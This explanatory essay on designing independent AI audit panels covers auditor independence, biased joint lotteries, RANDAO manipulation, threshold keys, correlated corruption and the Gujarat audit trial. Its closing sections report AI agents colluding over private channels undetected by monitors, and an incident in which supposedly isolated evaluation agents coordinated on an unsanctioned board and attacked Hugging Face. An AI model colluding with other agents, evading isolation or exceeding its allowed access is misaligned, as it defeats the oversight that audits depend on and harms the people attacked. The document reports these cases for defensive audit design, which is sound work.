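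Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that regulators, not the banks, choose the examiners.

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public money. It also reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. An evaluator whose parent company has that much at stake in the partnership has a strong reason not to offend Anthropic.

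### Where Cleve's theorem applies

Cleve's theorem doesn't apply to most of an audit panel's work. The attacker in his theorem gains by learning a joint result and then quitting before it sends the last message the others need to compute it. An auditor who has inspected a developer can still write and publish a report if another auditor quits. If a warning from any one of five auditors is enough, the panel's decision is a logical OR, which parties can compute fairly even when most of them are corrupt.

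The theorem does apply when the auditors need a random choice that nobody controls, such as which data centre to inspect next. If three of the five may collude, the panel can't make that choice perfectly fair by exchanging messages alone. A related limit applies to exchanges in which neither side wants to go first. If two states swap secret lists of their AI chips, whichever receives the other's list first can leave without sending its own, much as either party can in Gordon and Katz's example.

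A vote on a verdict lies in between. An auditor that wants a model to pass can vote for it without waiting for the others, but waiting helps it avoid suspicion. The last of five auditors to vote can give its honest opinion whenever the verdict is already settled, and cheat only when the others are split two against two. If the other four are each right 90% of the time, they split this way in about 5% of cases. The corrupted auditor would decide the verdict in all of those cases and vote honestly in the rest.

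The panel can prevent this with commitments, as in Blum's coin toss. A corrupted auditor could still refuse to open its vote, as Alice could, unless the auditors also split their votes into shares that any three can combine. Three colluding auditors could then reconstruct the votes early, but they would already control the result.

### What courts, regulators and repeated dealings add

Cleve's attacker has to go silent at the right moment, and an outside authority can penalize silence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other industries already do. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a state has broken the rules if it won't cooperate.

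This is the rule that gives Bob the car if Alice hangs up. It works when applied to developers because everyone knows a developer wants to pass. Treating an auditor's silence the same way would be dangerous, because if a missing report counted as a failing grade, an auditor paid by a rival could fail a developer by not submitting one.

Courts can order a developer to hand over documents, enforce an auditor's right to publish, and punish an auditor who leaks secrets, none of which a protocol can do. But courts need evidence, and auditors who pool their keys in private don't leave any. A court order may also come long after the developer has released the model.

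Regulators could deal with the problem of who selects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This could deter auditors from colluding, because an auditor caught once would lose all its future work. However, a developer or government would only need to capture this one body to remove the honest auditors and leave the corrupt ones.

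Repeated dealings can deter cheating, but they can also encourage leniency. A developer that cheats its auditors this year will find it harder to get a credible audit next year, a deterrent that is absent from a one-off coin toss. But an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an honest warning would cost an auditor a contract worth $1 million a year for five years, and investigators discover one suppressed warning in ten. To outweigh the loss of the contract, a fine would have to exceed $50 million, which few auditing organisations could pay.

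It is easier to remove the temptation to favor the company under audit. At the third assurance level, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than that company pay the auditors. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. But an auditor who takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access, because as long as developers choose their evaluators, they can decline to invite a critic back.

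## Choosing auditors and inspection targets by joint lottery

A developer that picks its own evaluators can leave out its critics, and a regulator that picks them gives a briber a single target. A lottery among all qualified auditors avoids both problems, because nobody chooses the panel or knows its members before the draw. Three bribes are enough to control a fixed panel of five. If a lottery fills the five seats from a pool of 30, three auditors bribed beforehand would all get seats only about once in 400 draws.

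Anyone who runs the lottery alone can redraw in private until they get a panel they like. The parties therefore have to draw together, which amounts to a joint coin toss with many possible outcomes. Cleve's theorem limits how fair the draw can be if half or more of the participants may collude.

### The odds of a bad panel

Suppose that 9 of the 30 auditors are corrupted. They have a majority on a panel of five if they get at least three seats. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b people from a, the probability of this is

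[C(9, 3) × C(21, 2) + C(9, 4) × C(21, 1) + C(9, 5)] / C(30, 5) = 20,412 / 142,506,

or 14.3%. Now suppose that the colluders see the panel before anyone else and can force one new draw if they don't like it. Both draws fail them with probability 0.857 × 0.857, so they get their majority 26.6% of the time. In general, if a single draw succeeds with probability p, then k redraws raise this to

1 − (1 − p)^(k+1).

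| Panel size | Corrupted majority, one draw | With one redraw | With nine redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7% | 37.1% | 90.2% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 26.6% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 6.1% | 11.8% | 46.7% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nine colluders can never be a majority on a panel of 19, but 19 audits cost almost four times as much as five. Expelling whoever forced the redraw leaves eight colluders in a pool of 29, which only lowers their chance of a majority on a panel of five from 26.6% to 23.9%.

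The damage also depends on the panel's task. The colluders need all five seats to suppress every alarm, which they get once in 1,131 draws, or about once in 566 if they can force a redraw. If opening a developer's documents takes four of five keys, two colluders can block it. They get at least two seats 48% of the time, or 73% if they can force a redraw.

Redraws do even more harm when the lottery picks a place to inspect. Suppose a developer has 16 data centres and hides a forbidden training run in one of them. A fair draw of one site has a 1 in 16 chance of picking that one. If the developer can force one redraw, inspectors find the run only if both draws pick that site, and the chance falls to 1 in 256.

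Blum's protocol is enough if only the developer is likely to cheat and the inspectors are the side that commits. A corrupted inspector could still refuse to open the commitment when the draw selects a site they don't want inspected.

### How colluders get their redraws

With many parties, each commits to a random number, and their sum picks the panel. The last party to open its commitment can refuse, as Alice could. *SoK*, a survey of protocols for public randomness by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, calls this the last-revealer attack.

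If the others respond by starting again without the quitter, each colluder can force one redraw. Adding up the remaining numbers instead is worse, because k colluders can compute the panel for every combination of numbers they might withhold and choose among 2^k panels.

If all 30 auditors take part in the draw and the nine colluders open last, the colluders can choose among 512 panels by deciding which of their numbers to withhold. Even for a panel of 15, at least one of these has a colluding majority 97% of the time. For a panel of five, they can get a majority 79% of the time by withholding at most one number.

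### Ethereum's random number

The best-documented case of this weakness is RANDAO, the random number that the blockchain Ethereum uses to choose who proposes the next blocks of transactions. Ethereum divides time into 6.4-minute epochs of 32 slots each. In each slot, one validator, a participant who has put down a deposit, may propose a block and earn a reward.

The proposer signs the epoch number, and the protocol XORs a hash of that signature into RANDAO. Only one signature is valid, so the proposer can't choose its contribution, but it can skip its turn and leave RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of epoch N determines the 32 proposers of epoch N+2.

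A group that controls the last two slots can therefore choose among four outcomes by proposing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. It loses a reward for each block it skips. With the last k slots, it can choose among 2^k outcomes.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a group can gain this way. They modelled a single group that plays against honest validators and wants as many slots as possible. Its best next move depends on how many slots in a row it holds at the end of the epoch. There are only 33 possibilities, so a laptop can find the best strategy. With that strategy, a group with 20% of all deposits gets 20.68% of the slots.

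A rough calculation shows why the gain is so small. A group with 20% of the deposits expects 6.4 slots in an epoch, and chance typically moves this up or down by about 2.3. When the group holds the last slot, it can compare the future epochs that would result from publishing or skipping its block, and skip if the extra slots are worth more than the lost reward. This gains about 0.8 of a slot on average. But the group holds the last slot in only one epoch out of five, so its income rises by less than 3%. The rest of the gain comes from epochs in which it holds several final slots.

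Some slots are worth more than others, because proposers also profit from choosing and ordering transactions. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the model to include these profits. In one of its examples, the group earns a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks if it proposes five or more blocks in a row, because it can then manipulate a price.

| Share of deposits | Share of slots with the best strategy | Gain over honesty, equal slots | Gain over honesty, bonus for five in a row |
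|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

The bonus is an illustration. Alpturer and colleagues describe systematic profits from several blocks in a row as currently weak on Ethereum, and they found that longer epochs reduce the gain. Fines for skipped blocks can make honesty the best strategy again if they are heaviest for the last slots and rise with the number of blocks skipped.

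### Aiming at a single slot

A group may care more about one particular slot than about its average income. In 2023, *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* mentioned that a group could steer RANDAO to win a slot in which a valuable sale takes place. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) studied such attacks in detail. The attacker skips its own blocks and forks the blockchain so that the network drops blocks others have proposed. Several epochs before the target, it works its way into the final slots. Each time it can choose between outcomes, it then picks one that keeps it in a good position, until the target comes up.

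*RANDAO target slot attack analysis* summarizes simulations of an attack that uses a nearly optimal strategy computed for each epoch. A group with 28% of the deposits, the share of the largest pool at the time, wins any chosen slot 65% of the time. With 33%, it wins 99.5% of the time. An honest group's chance of winning the slot would equal its share of the deposits.

Nobody seems to have caught a validator doing this. Alpturer and Weinberg measured how often validators missed each of an epoch's 32 slots over about 18 months, or some four million slots in total. Validators missed 0.95% on average, and no more than usual at the end of an epoch. This is good evidence that no large group was routinely skipping final slots, but weaker evidence against an occasional attack on a single slot. In the simulations, an attacker with 28% of the deposits chooses among 24 outcomes on average while giving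 up only 1.1 of its own blocks and removing 0.5 of other validators'. Network faults could just as well explain a few missing blocks.

For a panel of auditors, the attack on a single slot is the better comparison, because a developer may care very much about who examines one dangerous model before its release, even if it doesn't care about its average audit over ten years.

### Making silence useless

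With an honest majority, the parties can remove the bias entirely. The 30 auditors can each hold a share of a signing key, so that any 16 of them can together sign a text such as "panel for March". A hash of the signature picks the panel. Each text must have only one valid signature, whichever 16 auditors take part. Computing the signature early would take 16 colluders. Blocking it would take 15, because any 16 auditors can sign without the rest, so the draw is safe against any 14 colluders.

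*DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018) explains why such a scheme must prevent colluders from blocking the output as well as from reading it early. If they can stop a signature from appearing, any restart or substitute biases the results.

Nine colluders among 30 auditors are well below this limit, so Cleve's theorem does not rule out a fair draw if the whole pool takes part. If 15 of the 30 are corrupted, the theorem applies, but even a perfectly fair lottery would then give a panel of five a corrupted majority half the time. A fair draw would still be useful, because only 2% of panels would have no honest member to raise an alarm.

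The auditors could also use an existing service such as drand, a network of servers that jointly sign at regular intervals and publish random values derived from the signatures. More than half of the servers must sign, so users must trust a majority of the operators. According to drand's *Security Model*, the operators must also trust a coordinator to compile the list of servers honestly when they set up the network.

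If too many operators collude, they can compute every future value but can't change any of them. In an audit, predictable selections are almost as harmful as biased ones. A briber who knows next year's panel needs only three bribes to control it, and a developer that knows the next inspection site can clean it up before the inspectors arrive. Refreshing the shares doesn't help once a coalition has the key, so the operators have to create a new key.

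An attacker can also knock about half of drand's servers offline, so that the rest can't produce the value without the attacker's contribution. The attacker then sees the value first and decides when to release it. This delays the draw but doesn't change the result, as long as the auditors wait. If their rules call for another source when no value appears by Friday, the attacker can withhold a value it dislikes and force a redraw. The rules should therefore specify one future value and allow no substitute.

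Ethereum could adopt a similar method. *Unpredictable RANDAO* proposes that a committee, instead of a single validator, produce each contribution with a joint signature. An attacker who controls the last k slots could then choose among k + 1 outcomes instead of 2^k, or 5 instead of 16 when k = 4.

In a doctoral dissertation, Choi describes a gap between theory and practice, because most designs for public randomness assume an honest majority and some draws can't rely on one. For example, if only a developer and a regulator take part, each is half of the group, so a single dishonest party rules out an honest majority.

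### Hiding the result until silence comes too late

When the parties can't rely on an honest majority, they can use the delay functions mentioned earlier, which need only one honest participant. In a protocol that Choi and colleagues call Unicorn++, which requires no commitments, everyone publishes a random number within, say, an hour, and someone then feeds a hash of all the numbers into a function that takes a day to compute.

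The best-known delay functions repeatedly square a number and keep the remainder after dividing by a large number, the modulus. With a modulus of 77 and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The results repeat so soon because the numbers are small. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The person who computes the answer can add a proof that others can check quickly.

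Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, but they can replace the exponent with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, so the result is 2⁴ = 16. The participants must therefore trust whoever generated the modulus to have discarded its factors, or use a delay function without such a shortcut. They must also estimate how fast an attacker's machine is. An attacker with chips ten times faster than everyone else's needs 2.4 hours instead of a day. That is still too long to help it bias the draw, but it would learn the result almost a day before the others.

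A variant called Bicorn avoids the delay when everyone cooperates. The parties use commitments that others can force open with a long computation. If all the parties open their own commitments, the result appears at once. If a colluder refuses, the others recover its number a day later, so it can't change the result. But the colluder has seen everyone else's numbers, so it knows the result a day early. This may be tolerable when choosing a panel but not when choosing the target of a surprise inspection, for which the simpler Unicorn++ is better.

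Delay functions suit audits better than they suit blockchains, because an audit panel that sits for months can wait a day for its members to be drawn, while Ethereum needs new proposers every 6.4 minutes.

### More rounds or outside sources

Two parties who want to trust only the cryptography, and not operators or delay functions, can use the many-round protocols described earlier, whose bias shrinks as 1/r. For example, a developer and a regulator can pick one of 16 data centres with four coin tosses. At 100 rounds per toss, each toss has a bias of at most about 0.25 percentage points, so the result needed to select a given site comes up at least 49.75% of the time. Over four tosses, a cheating developer can therefore lower the chance of inspecting a site it wants to hide from 6.25% to no less than about 6.13%. A forced redraw would lower it to 0.4%. The method works less well with many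 parties, because the bias is larger and falls more slowly as rounds are added.

For very large pools, the lightest-bin method of choosing a committee needs no joint coin toss, since each party picks its own bin. The method works poorly for 30 auditors. Suppose there are two bins and the nine colluders pick last. If 15 or more of the 21 honest auditors pick the same bin, the colluders can make the other bin the lighter one and still have a majority in it. They can therefore get a majority about 8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a fair draw of 15.

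Public randomness from outside is the easiest to use, but each source has its own insiders. Choi and colleagues consider several:

- The US standards agency NIST publishes random values, but users can't check how it produces them. A dishonest operator could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The results would pass every statistical test, and the operator could predict them all.
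- Traders can nudge stock prices with unusual orders, and an exchange can block trades or misreport data.
- Bitcoin miners can withhold a block whose random-looking digits they dislike.

Feeding stock prices or Bitcoin data into a delay function makes manipulation much harder, because an insider can't tell in time which change would help. Choi and colleagues caution that nobody has formally analysed what it would cost to manipulate this combination.

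### When the remaining bias matters

The same bias matters more when the bad outcome is supposed to be rarer. One extra percentage point raises the chance of a corrupted majority from 14.3% to 15.3% for a panel of five, which hardly matters, but from 0.7% to 1.7% for a panel of 15, which undoes much of the benefit of the larger panel.

If redraws are unlimited, colluders can keep redrawing until they get a bad panel, whatever its size, as long as a bad draw is possible. A lottery organiser should therefore worry first about rules that lead to redraws, such as restarting after a lost connection or leaving out missing contributions. Deposits can discourage a party from going silent, but a developer with a product worth billions may be willing to forfeit one.

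An audit draw that avoids these mistakes can easily make its bias negligible, either with a joint signature by an honest majority of the pool or with a delay function and one honest participant. The number of corrupted auditors in the pool then matters much more than the fairness of the toss. If 12 of the 30 auditors are corrupted instead of 9, a perfectly fair draw gives a panel of five a corrupted majority 30% of the time, which is worse than having 9 corrupted auditors and a redraw. For a panel of 15, going from 9 to 12 corrupted auditors raises the chance in a fair draw from 0.7% to 13%.

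A lottery also protects only against bribes paid before the draw. Once the panel's names are public, three bribes are again enough to control five auditors, and a panel that works inside a company for four months gives a briber plenty of time to offer them. The organisers can shorten this period by drawing the panel just before the work begins and replacing its members often.

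## When auditors are corrupted together

Neither a fair lottery nor a threshold of 2 of 5 helps much if whatever corrupts one auditor tends to corrupt the others. Auditors may depend on the same client for their income, keep their keys with the same company, or search for flaws with the same language model.

Suppose that each of five auditors has a 10% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are corrupted is

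10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or 0.86%. All five are corrupted in only one panel out of 100,000.

Each auditor still has a 10% chance of being corrupted, but half of that now comes from a shared cause, which occurs 5% of the time and corrupts all five at once. When that cause is absent, each auditor is corrupted independently with probability 1/19, which keeps the total at 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.10. Three or more are now corrupted 5.1% of the time, and all five 5% of the time. Someone who vetted the auditors one by one would notice no change, since each still has a 10% chance.

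How much this matters depends on the task:

| Corrupted auditors needed | Example of the harm | All causes independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocking documents that need all five keys | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 | Blocking documents that need four keys | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | Passing a dangerous model by majority vote | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 4 | Misusing documents that need four keys | 0.046% | 5.0% |
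| 5 | Suppressing every alarm | 0.001% | 5.0% |

When auditors are corrupted together, harm that one or two of them can do becomes a little rarer, because the same amount of corruption is concentrated in fewer panels. The risk increases most for the tasks that seemed safest, and suppressing every alarm becomes 5,000 times as likely.

Adding auditors doesn't solve the problem:

| Panel size | Corrupted majority, independent causes | Corrupted majority, half the risk shared |
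|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

A panel of any size has at least a 5% chance of a corrupted majority, because that is the chance that the shared cause occurs. If the organisers cut the chance of the shared cause to 1%, a panel of five has a corrupted majority only 1.6% of the time, even if each auditor's total risk of corruption stays at 10%.

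A shared cause also means that catching one corrupted auditor is evidence against the rest. If half the risk is shared, the chance that any other given auditor is corrupted rises from 10% to 53%, whereas it stays at 10% if the causes are independent.

### Lists of coalitions instead of a number

In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the number t with a list. Their adversary structure lists every coalition that a protocol must withstand, and the adversary may corrupt any one coalition on it. If a coalition is on the list, so is every smaller group within it. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, restate the conditions under which parties can compute every function securely against an adversary with unlimited computing power:

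- If the corrupted parties are semi-honest, no two coalitions on the list may together include every party.
- If they are malicious and the parties have only private lines, no three coalitions may together include every party. This gives security with no chance of error.
- If they are malicious but the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error, it is again enough that no two coalitions include everyone.

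The familiar thresholds are the special cases in which the list contains every group of t parties. Two such groups can include everyone when 2t ≥ n, so ruling this out requires t < n/2, and three can when 3t ≥ n, so ruling that out requires t < n/3.

Suppose the same developer pays auditors A, B and C, while D and E have other clients. An ordinary majority scheme withstands any two corrupt auditors, but not A, B and C together, the coalition the organisers have most reason to fear. The organisers can protect against that coalition if they give up protection against D and E, an unlikely coalition. The scheme can still withstand every other pair, because D and E are the only pair that makes up all five auditors when combined with A, B and C.

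Shamir's scheme can implement this. A, B and C get one share of a key each, D and E get two each, and any four of the seven shares open the documents. The three paid auditors hold only three shares, so they can't open the documents alone or block D and E, who hold four. The organisers can weight votes in the same way.

Weighting the votes lowers the number of corrupted auditors the panel can always tolerate from 2 of 5 to 1 of 5, because D and E can now misuse the key together. But the panel may still be safer. Suppose the developer corrupts A, B and C together 10% of the time, and D and E are each corrupted 10% of the time, independently. If each auditor has one vote, the panel has a corrupted majority 10% of the time. With weighted votes, a corrupted majority requires both D and E, or the trio and at least one of them, which happens 2.8% of the time. This matches the figure for three independent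 auditors in the second table, because three auditors who depend on one developer protect the panel about as much as one auditor would.

If D and E have the same owner, both groups belong on the list, and together they include every auditor. No arrangement of shares can then withstand both, so the organisers have to end one of the ties or add an auditor who belongs to neither group.

The condition for malicious parties without a broadcast channel is harder to meet. The trio, D alone and E alone together include all five auditors, so with only private lines the panel is no better off than three parties with one traitor. Fitzi and colleagues show that the designer can relax this condition by also listing how each coalition might misbehave. If the trio might leak secrets but would not lie, while D or E might lie, the panel does not need a broadcast channel as long as it accepts a tiny chance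 of error.

Lists can get long, since five auditors can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and 30 can form more than a billion. Fitzi and colleagues prove that for some lists, the work a protocol requires grows faster than any polynomial in the number of parties. This hardly matters for a small panel, where the difficulty is knowing which auditors might be corrupted together. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which would give the organisers part of the list but would miss groups linked by secret payments.

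Auditors may be corrupted together because of a bribe, a shared supplier or a shared mistake. Counting the corrupted auditors doesn't distinguish between these causes, but a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

### Bribery and pressure

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire and pay a private auditor every year. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

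Plants were still paying less than a thorough audit cost. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Most of the plants were textile plants, but the plants that reported a payment had paid only about 24,000 rupees on average. Some auditors had probably never taken the readings they reported.

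The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. After a random 20% of visits, independent experts arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
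4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes reduced these false reports by 80%. Average pollution from these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

False readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73% of their readings in that range, while the independent experts found only 19% there. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% and the experts found 14%, so auditors were still reporting too many readings just below the limit.

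Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The corruption therefore came largely from the arrangement rather than from a few dishonest people. Screening auditors for good character would have missed it, and so would hiring a second auditor for each plant on the same terms, because the second would have had the same reason to please the client.

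The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that accuracy pay helped in its own right. Auditors also had reason to fear the rechecks, since one who falsified readings on ten visits would have had only an 11% chance of escaping them all.

Increasing inspections alone achieved less. In another part of the trial, extra visits by retired officials of the regulator raised government inspections from two to four a year. According to the preliminary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. Several more steps were still needed before an inspection could lead to a penalty. An AI audit panel that finds problems may be equally ineffective if nobody acts on its findings.

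Gujarat's regulator revised its scheme in January 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, the new rules included random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

AI auditing could borrow all of these measures, but rechecks would be harder. A chimney has a true level of emissions that a second team can measure a week later. A second team can also rerun an evaluation of an AI model if it gets the same version and settings. But it can't settle by measurement whether the model is safe enough to release, so random rechecks suit the factual parts of an audit better than its final judgement.

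Other remedies are meant to break up an existing conspiracy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes leniency programmes, which reward the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A similar rule could let the first auditor to report a bribe keep its accreditation.

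Idowu and colleagues also list staff rotation, which keeps overseers from gradually adopting the views of those they oversee. Rotation was of limited use in Gujarat, where auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, because the same plant paid the next auditor.

### Shared dependence

Auditors can be corrupted together even if nobody bribes them. In March 2022, thieves took more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin bridge, which moved funds between the blockchain of the game Axie Infinity and Ethereum. Nine validators each held a key, and any five could approve a withdrawal, so in theory the bridge could withstand the theft of four keys.

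Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis needed only one more key. According to the company, the fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thieves got all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis.

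The design was weak even without the forgotten permission, because two break-ins would have been enough for the theft. The permission reduced this to one. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw funds.

Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight signatures out of nine. By the n + 1 rule, any two validators could then freeze withdrawals, so Sky Mavis, which held four keys, could do so alone. Spreading the keys among independent operators would have addressed the cause more directly.

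Central payment and random assignment would not have prevented the theft, since no validator needed to be dishonest. To address shared dependence, organisers should count the people, companies and machines whose failure would compromise several auditors. For an audit panel, these might include a cloud provider that stores everyone's notes, a contractor who administers two auditors' computers, or a parent company. The organisers can then work out the smallest number of break-ins that would defeat the panel. If this is smaller than the number of auditors an attacker would nominally need to corrupt, they should separate the systems or change the weights. They need to repeat this check regularly, because temporary permissions like the DAO's can remain in place after they are needed.

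### Shared error

Honest auditors with separate employers and separate computers can still make the same mistake. The opening calculation also covers this case. If five honest auditors are each wrong 10% of the time, and half of each auditor's errors come from one blind spot they all share, their majority verdict is wrong 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.86% if their errors were independent.

Shared blind spots also limit how many flaws a panel can find. In the earlier example, five auditors who each notice 60% of flaws find 99% between them, but only because their errors are independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of all flaws are invisible to the method they all use, and each auditor notices 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but the five together find only 80%, and adding more auditors who use the same method cannot raise the total above that. Replacing one of the five with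 an auditor who uses a different method and notices 60% of both kinds of flaw raises the total to 92%.

Auditors who rely on language models to read code, documents or records of a model's behaviour may make the same mistakes, even if they use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

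The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure the chance that one model catches another's mistake. The study also used models from 2025 or earlier, and answering test questions is different from auditing. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) still calls it a conjecture, for the review of research by AI systems, that models trained alike share blind spots. Other researchers have shown that models favour text they wrote themselves, although later studies found that part of this preference reflects real differences in quality.

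Dong and Chen propose that a model from one company should always check the work of a model from another. The checker sees only the finished work, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. They tested the idea on 30 pieces of work with 43 planted defects, but a later audit of their project found that the trial had not been properly blinded. Their corrected results show only that models from two companies interpret the same rulebook differently, not that either interprets it better.

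They don't claim that using two companies removes shared errors, since both models probably learned from much of the same public text. Their protocol therefore begins with ordinary scripts that check units, file formats, missing records and the like. If a script finds a serious failure, no model can overrule it. The scripts can't judge whether a model is dangerous, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

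Planted flaws could also help organisers measure how independent their auditors are. In the example above, each auditor misses 40% of flaws. Two independent auditors would both miss 16% of them, but two auditors with the shared blind spot would both miss 25%. If the organisers plant the same flaws for everyone and record who misses what, they can spot this kind of excess overlap before relying on the panel. This works only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones.

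### When the auditors are AI agents

Copies of one AI model share their training and often a supplier, and they may also collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied small teams of AI agents that had to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and measured whether the pair did better at the others' expense.

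Without any instruction to collude, the pair's advantage increased with 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence, because at least 11 of 19 would show an increase by chance about one time in three if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, 15 of 19 models showed an increase, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The agents can collude when prompted, but whether they tend to do so unprompted remains uncertain.

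Reading the agents' messages was not enough to detect the collusion. An AI judge's suspicion rating for the unprompted pairs rose by a point or more, on a scale of 0 to 5, with only two of the 19 models. Other agents planned collusion in their messages but didn't carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion. Their experiments can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel, and most teams used copies of a single model.

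In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Organisers who use several AI agents as auditors should therefore test whether the agents can reach one another, and should put all copies of a model on the list as a single coalition.

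Penalties are harder to apply to AI agents than to people. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can replace a sanctioned model with a slightly altered version to reset its reputation. The penalty would have to fall on the organisation that runs the agent.

### What auditors should have in common

Independent auditors still need some common methods. In Gujarat, the experts measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was evidence of a false report. If two auditors test an AI model in different ways, their results may differ only because the tests do, and a corrupted auditor can use this to excuse a false report.

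Common rules also make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement for this reason, along with a standardised audit process whose procedures others can reproduce where feasible. But they would leave auditors free to choose specific methods and define their own measures. If every auditor used the same published tests, a developer could prepare its model for them, and all the auditors would miss whatever the tests don't cover.

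A panel can combine the two approaches by having all its members run a small set of common tests and then search for problems in their own ways. If five auditors run the same test on the same model and report the same result, that is good evidence that none of them falsified it, but the five results count as only one test of whether the model is safe.
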